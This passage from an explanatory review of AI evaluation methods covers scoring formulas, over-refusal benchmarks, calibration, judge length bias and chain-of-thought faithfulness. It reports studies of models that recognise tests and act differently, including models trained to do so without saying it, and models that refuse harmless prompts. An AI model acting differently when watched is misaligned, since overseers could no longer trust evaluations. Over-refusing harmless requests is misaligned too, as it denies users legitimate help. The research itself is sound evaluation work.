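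### Changing the model's recognition directly

Researchers can keep the scenario the same and change the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test. The usual technique, steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's activity while it writes. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered several open models towards and away from test awareness. The models' safety behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

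*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of this kind, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced much less suspicion that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. But a model might also use a feature for suspicious content to notice suspicious requests. If so, suppressing it would increase misbehaviour whether or not the model recognised the test.

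Such side effects are common enough that *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studied them directly, using patterns for traits such as openness that have no obvious connection with refusal. Steering along patterns like these can change how often jailbreaks succeed, because the patterns overlap with the activity that produces refusals. Strong steering can also damage the output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings.

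It is also hard to confirm that a model's recognition of a test has changed. Heidari and colleagues measured recognition in six open models in two ways. They looked for an internal pattern that separated benchmark questions from real conversations, and they had another model judge whether the output mentioned a test. The pattern separated the two kinds of prompt in every model, but its correlation with the judge's scores never exceeded 0.19, about the same as for random patterns.

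A model can still behave differently in tests after mentions of the test are removed from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to write type hints, which label the kind of data a program uses, more often in tests than in ordinary work. They then regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detected mention of a test. The difference in type hints was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because they had trained the models to behave this way, the result shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but not how often this happens.

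Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, went furthest in separating the intended change from the off-target one. They found the neurons in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average activity in the other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, fixing 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that voiced awareness of being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less. Fixing random neurons had little effect.

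Refusals of harmful requests fell as well, but the drop in voiced test awareness cannot fully explain this. Feng and colleagues looked at questions where QwQ-32B voiced no awareness with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons.

They then repeated the intervention but restored the part of the neurons' output that pointed in the direction associated with refusal. Suppose the model refuses 60% of requests normally, 50% under the first intervention and 55% with that part restored. Half of the 10-point decrease then came from disturbing refusal directly. The other 5 points can be divided between responses that originally mentioned a test and those that did not.

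In the real data, disturbing refusal directly accounted for 48% to 57% of the decrease. Responses that had mentioned a test accounted for 4% to 10%, with intervals that include zero. Unspoken awareness in the other responses could explain at most the remaining 39% to 47%, and other internal changes may account for some of that. An evaluator who attributed the whole decrease to recognition would have overstated its effect by a factor of about two or more.

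These proportions come from one model, and the refusal direction may not capture everything that leads to a refusal. The results also depended on how many neurons were fixed. On AgentHarm, fixing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced voiced awareness but barely changed refusals. Fixing more neurons reduced refusals further, even though voiced awareness was already near zero. Repeating an intervention at several strengths can therefore reveal an off-target change that a single strong intervention would hide.

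## Choosing a scoring formula that does not reward the wrong thing

Some nuisance features enter a metric through the formula that turns a model's answers into a score. For example, a constant policy, which gives the same answer to every question, can beat real models under one formula but do no better than chance when the same answers are scored with another. Trying a different formula takes little work because the evaluator already has the answers.

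### The counts behind the formulas

In R-Judge, for example, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 301 unsafe records and 270 benign ones. A confusion matrix sorts a model's answers into four groups, here with "unsafe" as the positive answer.

| | Model answers "unsafe" | Model answers "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Record is unsafe | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
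| Record is benign | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Three shares follow from these counts. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, specificity is the share of benign records that it recognises as benign, and precision is the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

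R-Judge's official metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so if someone added 1,000 benign records and a model labelled all of them correctly, its score would stay the same.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so both classes count equally no matter how many records each contains. It is Youden's J on a different scale, since $J = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$.

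### A model that always answers "unsafe"

Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of records that are unsafe. A policy that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A share $p$ of its answers are correct, so its precision is $p$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

On R-Judge, the share of unsafe records is $p = 301/571 = 0.527$, so a constant policy that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from benign ones to some degree. The constant policy's balanced accuracy is $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$, the same as random guessing.

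The table compares both constant policies with four real models. The real models' recall figures and most of their F1 scores are calculated from published specificity and balanced accuracy, so rounding could make them slightly inaccurate.

| Model or policy | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Always "benign" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
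| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost every record unsafe, yet its F1 was about the same as o3-mini's. GPT-4.1-nano was better than Llama at separating the two classes, but its F1 was lower than the constant policy's. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both classes and scored well under either formula, so the choice of formula matters most for models that favor one answer.

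F1 also changes with the mix of records. Suppose a model has a recall and a specificity of 0.8 on any test set.

| Share of unsafe records | F1 of the model | F1 of always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The model's balanced accuracy is 0.8 in every row, and the constant policy's is 0.5. A benchmark designer could raise the model's F1 by adding unsafe records, without changing the model, but when 90% of records are unsafe, the constant policy has the higher F1. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the constant policy's score on the same data.

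### Why specificity is not a cure

The choice of formula also affects how closely the score follows general capability. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU is 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, 0.40 for recall and 0.16 for specificity. An evaluator who wanted a metric unrelated to capability might therefore choose specificity.

Scoring by specificity replaces one nuisance feature, capability, with another, reluctance to answer "unsafe". A model that labels every record benign has a specificity of 1 but misses every unsafe record. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, missed about 45% of the unsafe records.

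This reluctance varies a lot between models. For the 18 models with published specificity and balanced accuracy, recall and specificity have a Spearman correlation of about −0.7. Models that caught more unsafe records also tended to raise more false alarms, which would be expected if the models differed mainly in how readily they answered "unsafe".

Averaging the two shares cancels much of this difference, so the result mostly measures the ability to tell the records apart. This is probably why balanced accuracy correlates more strongly with capability than either share does. Judging a long record of an agent's actions requires comprehension and reasoning, so the correlation may reflect what this test is meant to measure.

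Balanced accuracy also treats a 10-point loss of recall as equal to a 10-point loss of specificity. If the model's warnings go to a person who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, a missed unsafe record may be much worse than a false alarm. The evaluator can then weight recall more heavily, but this raises the score of a policy that always answers "unsafe". With weights of 0.8 on recall and 0.2 on specificity, that policy scores 0.8.

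### When refusing more means refusing everything

Refusal metrics often count only one class of request. The usual score for a jailbreak defence is the share of attacks it stops, so a defence that made the model refuse every request would score 100%.

Real defences have a milder form of this problem. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applied several published defences to two models and found that most increased refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The defence that stopped the largest number of harmful prompts also refused the most harmless ones.

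One reason is that harmless and harmful requests can look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a program. A model that associates the word "kill" with harmful requests may refuse to answer it.

Cui and colleagues built a test from prompts like this. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used three other models to filter out any that remained harmful. The test has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, refusal rates on the harmful prompts and on the hard harmless ones had a Spearman correlation of 0.89.

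Refusal rates on the hard subset overstate how often models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use, because the subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused. This selection may also concentrate the harmful prompts that the filter missed, which models would be right to refuse. The researchers estimate that such prompts make up under 2% of the full set.

More recent models show a similar link on newly written prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses harmful prompts generated from records of AI incidents and harmless ones generated from Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects. Across 24 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, those that handled a larger share of harmful prompts safely also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones (correlation 0.84).

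The evidence from XSTest, an older set of 250 handwritten harmless prompts, is less consistent. On ten models, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between XSTest scores and safety on their new harmful prompts, so the safer models tended to do worse on XSTest. But XSTest scores did not track the team's own measure of over-refusal (−0.25, not statistically significant), while OR-Bench scores did (0.78).

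XSTest may have become too easy. When Wang and colleagues ran it, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, but no other model refused more than 15%. Every model refused at least 83% of the harmful prompts in the accompanying set. A test with so little variation cannot show much about whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. This may be one reason some studies, including *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, find almost no link.

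### Separating judgement from readiness to refuse

Signal detection theory lets us separately measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence for it exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusal, the theory treats the model as if it gathered evidence that a request is harmful and refused when that evidence exceeded a threshold.

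In the standard version, the evidence for harmful and harmless requests follows two normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called d-prime. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests refused and $F$ is the share of harmless requests refused, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching position on a standard normal distribution, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) = 1.645$. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions. Lower values mean that the model refuses more readily.

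Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and 5%. Their values are

$$d'_1 = 1.645 - (-0.253) = 1.90, \qquad d'_2 = 1.036 - (-1.645) = 2.68.$$

A metric that counts only refusals of harmful requests puts the first model ten points ahead, but the second is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the theory's assumptions hold, lowering the second model's threshold until it refused 95% of harmful requests would make it refuse only 15% of harmless ones.

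Until someone makes that change, the second model lets through 15% of harmful requests and the first only 5%. A company that served many malicious users and had to choose between the models as delivered could reasonably prefer the first. It needs the two refusal rates to make that decision, because d-prime describes what a different threshold could achieve.

The next table applies the formulas to five of the models that Deniz and colleagues tested. It approximates each model's refusal rate by the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely, which also includes prompts it answered without causing harm.

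| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | d-prime | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 99.3% | 32.2% | 2.92 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 16.1% | 3.36 | −0.69 |
| Claude-4.5 | 93.2% | 3.2% | 3.34 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 68.6% | 0.4% | 3.14 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 3.9% | 2.23 | 0.65 |

Claude-3.5 has the highest safety rate of the five but only the fourth-highest d-prime, because it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude-4.5 separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well. They differ mainly in their refusal thresholds, which explains the six-point gap in their safety rates.

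The last two rows show a weakness of d-prime. Grok 4 and GPT-4o have nearly the same safety rate, and their refusal rates on harmless prompts differ by only 3.5 points, but their d-primes differ by 0.9. The function $z$ changes steeply near 0 and 1, so a few refusals can change d-prime a lot. Youden's J for the same two models is 0.68 and 0.64.

$z$ is infinite when the refusal rate is 0 or 1. The usual remedy, described in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing. A model that refuses all 47 of 47 harmful requests then has a rate of $47.5/48 = 0.990$, and $z$ is 2.31. If it refused 470 of 470, $z$ would be 3.07. A perfect record on a longer test therefore produces a higher d-prime, so researchers should compare models with perfect records only on the same number of requests.

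The protein-design test described at the start is a case of this kind, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both refused every dual-use request. With each of the 47 requests counted once, d-prime fell from about 2.7 to 1.6 as refusals of benign requests rose. The correction changes both values by almost the same amount, so the drop of 1.1 hardly depends on it.

D-prime can also show whether an intervention improved a model's judgement or only moved its threshold. Cui and colleagues added an instruction to several models' prompts telling them to be safe as well as helpful. Without it, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 62% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of the hard harmless ones. The instruction raised these rates by about 35 and 55 percentage points, but the model's d-prime is about 1.4 both before and after.

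The harmful-prompt score alone would have looked like a great improvement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to refusals and reaches the same general conclusion. The tradeoff is sometimes better, though. For Mistral Large, the instruction raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 20 points and refusals of harmless prompts by only about 10.

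Like any score, d-prime depends on the prompts. Nearly every model would score high if the harmless prompts were about gardening, and low if they were chosen because models refuse them. D-prime can rank models on one test, but a 2.5 on OR-Bench does not represent the same level of judgement as a 2.5 on XSTest.

### Averages over several tests

Safety leaderboards usually average many tests into one number, so the mix of tests affects the score in the same way a base rate does. If an average includes four tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless requests, a model that refuses everything scores 80%. Averaging the four refusal tests first, then averaging the result with the fifth test, lowers the score to 50%.

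Tests that favour opposite behaviour can also cancel out when averaged. Deniz and colleagues examined aiXamine, a leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two run its output through tools that detect harmful language. The average of all nine had almost no rank correlation (−0.04) with safety on the newly generated prompts, while the average of the seven refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.85.

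The researchers attribute the cancellation to models that refuse often and so give the detection tools little text to score. It is unclear why a short refusal should score badly on a test for harmful language, so the two tests may themselves have a scoring problem. Mixing tests does not always ruin a ranking. The published average of HELM Safety, another leaderboard, includes XSTest and a bias test but still correlated at 0.77 with safety on the new prompts, though across only ten models.

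### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters for safety because people may use a model's stated confidence to decide whether to check its work.

The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Take all the answers given with confidence $c$, and let $a$ be the share of them that are correct. Their average squared difference is

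$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second is the refinement term, which is smallest when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. This version uses only the confidence in the chosen answer, while the full Brier score for a multiple-choice question also includes the probabilities of the other options.

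| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.9 | Always 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Calibrated | 0.6 | Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated, aware of its guesses | 0.6 | 0.95 on half the answers, 0.25 on the rest | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The first model assigns 100% confidence to every answer, including the 10% that are wrong, yet it has the best Brier score. Its greater accuracy lowers the refinement term by much more than its overconfidence raises the calibration term. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.1 on average, and the square of that is only 0.01.

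Real models show the same pattern. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955 with their Brier scores, reversed so that higher is better. The correlation was 0.201 with root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average calibration term. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from about 26 models, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.55 if the models were independent, but it is clearly lower than the first.

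They found almost the same contrast among image classifiers (0.985 and 0.152). A score dominated by accuracy could also easily hide a decline in calibration. For example, chat models had a root-mean-square calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models.

The Brier score can still help compare calibration methods on one model. If a developer rescales the model's confidence without changing its answers or merging different confidence levels, the refinement term stays the same, so any improvement comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the score may isolate calibration in this case, but they still recommend the root-mean-square calibration error because the Brier score also reflects accuracy, which makes it a noisier signal of calibration.

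A model can also get zero calibration error by always reporting the same confidence, if that confidence equals its accuracy. The second model in the table does this by always reporting 60%, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The third model has the same accuracy and calibration error, but its confidence separates answers that are nearly always right from guesses. An evaluator who cares about this difference should report the refinement term or the AUROC alongside the calibration error. Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

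Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that expected calibration error, a close relative of root-mean-square calibration error, mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency towards confidence or caution. He tested three models in 168,000 trials to see whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes only that tendency. Raising the temperature changed the tendency but also made the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because temperature affects the answers as well as the confidence in them. An evaluator who adjusts such a setting therefore has to measure both again.

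## Correcting a score for a known feature

An evaluator who knows that a feature affects a score can try to remove its influence afterwards, by subtracting an estimated effect or dividing by a measure of the feature. This takes less work than building a new test, but it can make the score depend on another unwanted feature. Researchers have used such corrections to reduce AI judges' preference for long answers, with mostly good results. When researchers corrected a measure of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, the corrected measure correlated closely with accuracy.

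### Length control in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness rather than safety, but safety tests such as StrongREJECT also rely on language models as graders. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions. For each one, a language model judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studies the test with GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

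The judge prefers longer answers. AlpacaEval's designers had left this alone because people showed a similar preference, but developers could exploit the judge's preference further than they could probably have exploited people's. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left[(\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right],$$

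where $\mathrm{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first term is the overall difference between the two models. In the second, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The last term allows for how hard the instruction is for the baseline.

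The corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta\ell$ set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the first term is −0.4, the last is 0, $\phi_m$ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, the judge prefers the model with probability $\mathrm{logistic}(0.36) = 59\%$. At equal length, that probability is $\mathrm{logistic}(-0.4) = 40\%$, so the model loses to the baseline after the correction.

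To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
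| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Before the correction for length, one sentence in the prompt could move the baseline model's win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Length still has some effect: asking Claude 2.1 for detail raises its corrected score by 5 points, enough to match the standard GPT-4. Part of this remaining effect may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something useful.

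Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test of the difference gave p = 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Voters may like long answers for their own sake, so the Arena is an imperfect standard for judging a length correction.

### What the regression assumes

The regression estimates the length effect by comparing one model's answers to different instructions. If a model wins more often where its answers are long relative to the baseline's, $\phi_m$ is positive. $\phi_m$ is a fair estimate of the judge's bias only if those longer answers are not also better for reasons that the instruction term misses. If a model writes longer answers mainly on subjects where its answers are more accurate, the regression attributes wins to length that were due to accuracy, and the correction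 removes them.

Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this assumption. They truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the losing answers were then short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

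A simpler correction, the length-balanced win rate, did worse under this attack. It averages a model's results separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then combines the two averages. The attack raised this win rate by 40.8 points because it left very few answers in one of the groups.

The assumption becomes even more important when an evaluator wants to rank individual answers instead of models. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied the usual model for this, in which the log-odds that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

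$$(\theta_a + c\,x_a) - (\theta_b + c\,x_b),$$

plus a constant for the order in which the judge reads them. Here $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is wordy and 0 if it is terse, and $c$ is the judge's preference for wordiness. Only the sum $\theta + cx$ affects the predictions, so adding an amount to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting it from $c$ changes nothing.

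Suppose a judge prefers a wordy answer to a terse one 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. This could mean that the wordy answer is better by 1 and the judge is unbiased, that the answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of 1 toward wordiness, or that the wordy answer is worse by 1 and the bias is 2. Xu and colleagues confirmed that more data does not help, as even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which explanation was right.

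Statistical software returns an estimate anyway, because the evaluator has added the assumption that quality and length are unrelated. Whether the correction helps depends on whether this assumption holds for the answers being scored.

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers whose style was unrelated to their accuracy. They built each answer from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of how many statements were true. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the top five answers in the uncorrected ranking included 50% of the five best answers on average, compared with 82% in the corrected ranking.

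On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people also tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting the score for length therefore removed some of its information about quality, and the ranking recovered 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

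Human labels can supply the missing information. LLMBar is a collection of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. In some pairs, the worse answer looks more attractive. In one group of these, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. A correction fitted to the human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement barely changed (94% before and 93% after).

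Another way to estimate $c$ is to have the judge compare a terse and a wordy version of the same content. Quality cancels out, so the result gives $c$ directly. As with the double rewrites used on reward models, the estimate is too large if the wordy version also adds useful content.

An evaluator with few labels can at least use them to decide whether to correct. Xu and colleagues' rule applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials used only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of sets. Even with 40 comparisons, the rule applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

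### Length and style in newer judges

Some apparent length bias in AI judges is a preference that people share. In *Play Favorites* (2025), AI judges gave higher scores to longer answers, but this link effectively disappeared once the regression also included human scores for the same answers. This fits Reber and colleagues' argument that the length bias reported in reward models is partly an artefact. An evaluator who has human scores may therefore not need a separate correction for length.

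The size of the bias now depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but Xu and colleagues found that judges penalised obvious padding, so apparent substance seems to matter more than word count. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified all five of the best answers without any correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred terse answers, and the correction lowered the share of best answers it identified from 93% to 87%.

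It is too early to stop checking strong judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although they had almost stopped favouring answers because of their position. This can be consistent with Xu and colleagues' result. The best answers in their test were clearly better than the rest, so a mild verbosity bias could have left the top five unchanged and still decide closer cases.

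Evaluators can also correct a judge's errors without naming their cause. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge is right. Suppose the judge labels replies as safe or unsafe. Let $q_1$ be the share of safe replies that it labels safe, $q_0$ the share of unsafe replies that it labels unsafe, and $p$ the share of all replies that it labels safe. The true share of safe replies is then

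$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9, $q_0$ is 0.7 and the judge labels 60% of replies safe, the estimate is $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/0.6 = 50\%$.

This correction fails if the judge's error rates change from one model to the next. Suppose a new model also gives safe replies half the time, but its unsafe replies are longer and more polished, and the judge catches only 50% of them. The judge then labels $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of replies safe. With the old error rates, the formula gives 67%, an apparent improvement of 17 points that comes entirely from style. The evaluator needs some human labels for replies from each new model, or at least from models that write like it.

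### Measuring whether written reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because developers read chains of thought for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use indirect measures.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought and counted how often the answer was the same:

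$$U = \text{share of questions with the same answer in both conditions}.$$

A high $U$ counts as unfaithful because a model that gives the same answer with or without written reasoning may have settled on the answer first and written the reasoning afterwards. On seven of eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion, which suggested that larger models' reasoning is less faithful. Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to observe how the models reached their answers.

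Accuracy sets a lower bound on $U$. If a model is right on a share $a$ of questions without a chain of thought and on a share $b$ with one, both answers must be right, and therefore identical, on at least $a + b - 1$ of them. On a set of easy science questions, the largest model scored 96% both ways, so $U$ had to be at least 92% however the model reached its answers. On algebra problems it scored 28% and 43%, which gives no useful lower bound, and the chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers.

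### Dividing by letter repetition

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the experiment on three families of open models and found that very weak models also had high scores. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, got 24% of a set of harder science questions right, about as many as by guessing, but gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought 99.6% of the time. It chose the same letter almost regardless of the question, so we can't infer anything about its reasoning from how often the two answers matched.

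To correct for this habit, they asked each model the questions twice without a chain of thought, shuffling the answer options in between. If $N$ is the share of questions on which the model picked the same letter both times, the normalised score is

$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}.$$

The correction lowered the weak models' scores, as intended, but accuracy now predicted the normalised score. Across all the models and question sets, the share of variance explained by a linear fit on accuracy ($R^2$) was 0.025 for the original score and 0.74 for the normalised one.

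The formula gives one reason. An accurate model chooses by the content of the options, so when the right answer moves from B to D, so does its choice. With $k$ options in random order, the right answer keeps its old letter only $1/k$ of the time. So as a model becomes more accurate, $N$ falls from near 1 towards $1/k$, and dividing by a smaller $N$ gives a larger score.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $s$ of four-option questions and picks A on the rest. It repeats its letter on a quarter of the questions it knows and on all the others, so

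$$N = \frac{s}{4} + (1 - s) = 1 - 0.75s.$$

The next table applies this to three invented models that keep the same answer on 80% of questions when they write a chain of thought. The right answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

| Share of answers known | Accuracy | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |
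| 40% | 55% | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | 40% | 2.00 |

Reasoning changes the answers of all three models equally often, but the most accurate model's unfaithfulness score is two and a half times that of the least accurate. The scores differ only because they have different denominators.

However, the denominator cannot explain the whole correlation. Bentham and colleagues also shuffled the options between the two conditions and counted how often the model chose the same content, without dividing by anything. This version correlated even more strongly with accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.862). On the harder science questions, three Llama 2 models had accuracies of 54%, 65% and 77% with a chain of thought, and unfaithfulness scores of 52%, 63% and 75%.

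The original score probably had little relation to accuracy because weak models scored high by repeating a letter and strong models scored high by repeating the right answer. Both corrections removed the effect of letter repetition, so the corrected scores mostly reflected how often the model could identify the right answer.

Capable models may well depend less on their written reasoning, so the link with accuracy may be real, but reasoning can be faithful even when the answer doesn't depend on the text. Someone who can add 17 and 25 mentally may still write down the steps they used, and covering up the page would not change their answer. For this reason, Bentham and colleagues object to the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and they advise against using the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

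### Accuracy and confidence in later measures

Researchers can use human labels to test such measures on individual answers. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used a benchmark in which people had judged about 1,300 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They compared the measures by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of unfaithful from faithful chains.

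| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| Removing reasoning steps hardly changes the answer | 0.349 |
| Removing reasoning steps changes the answer a lot | 0.651 |
| Number of steps that earlier text does not support | 0.569 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 |
| Rating by a language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.771 |

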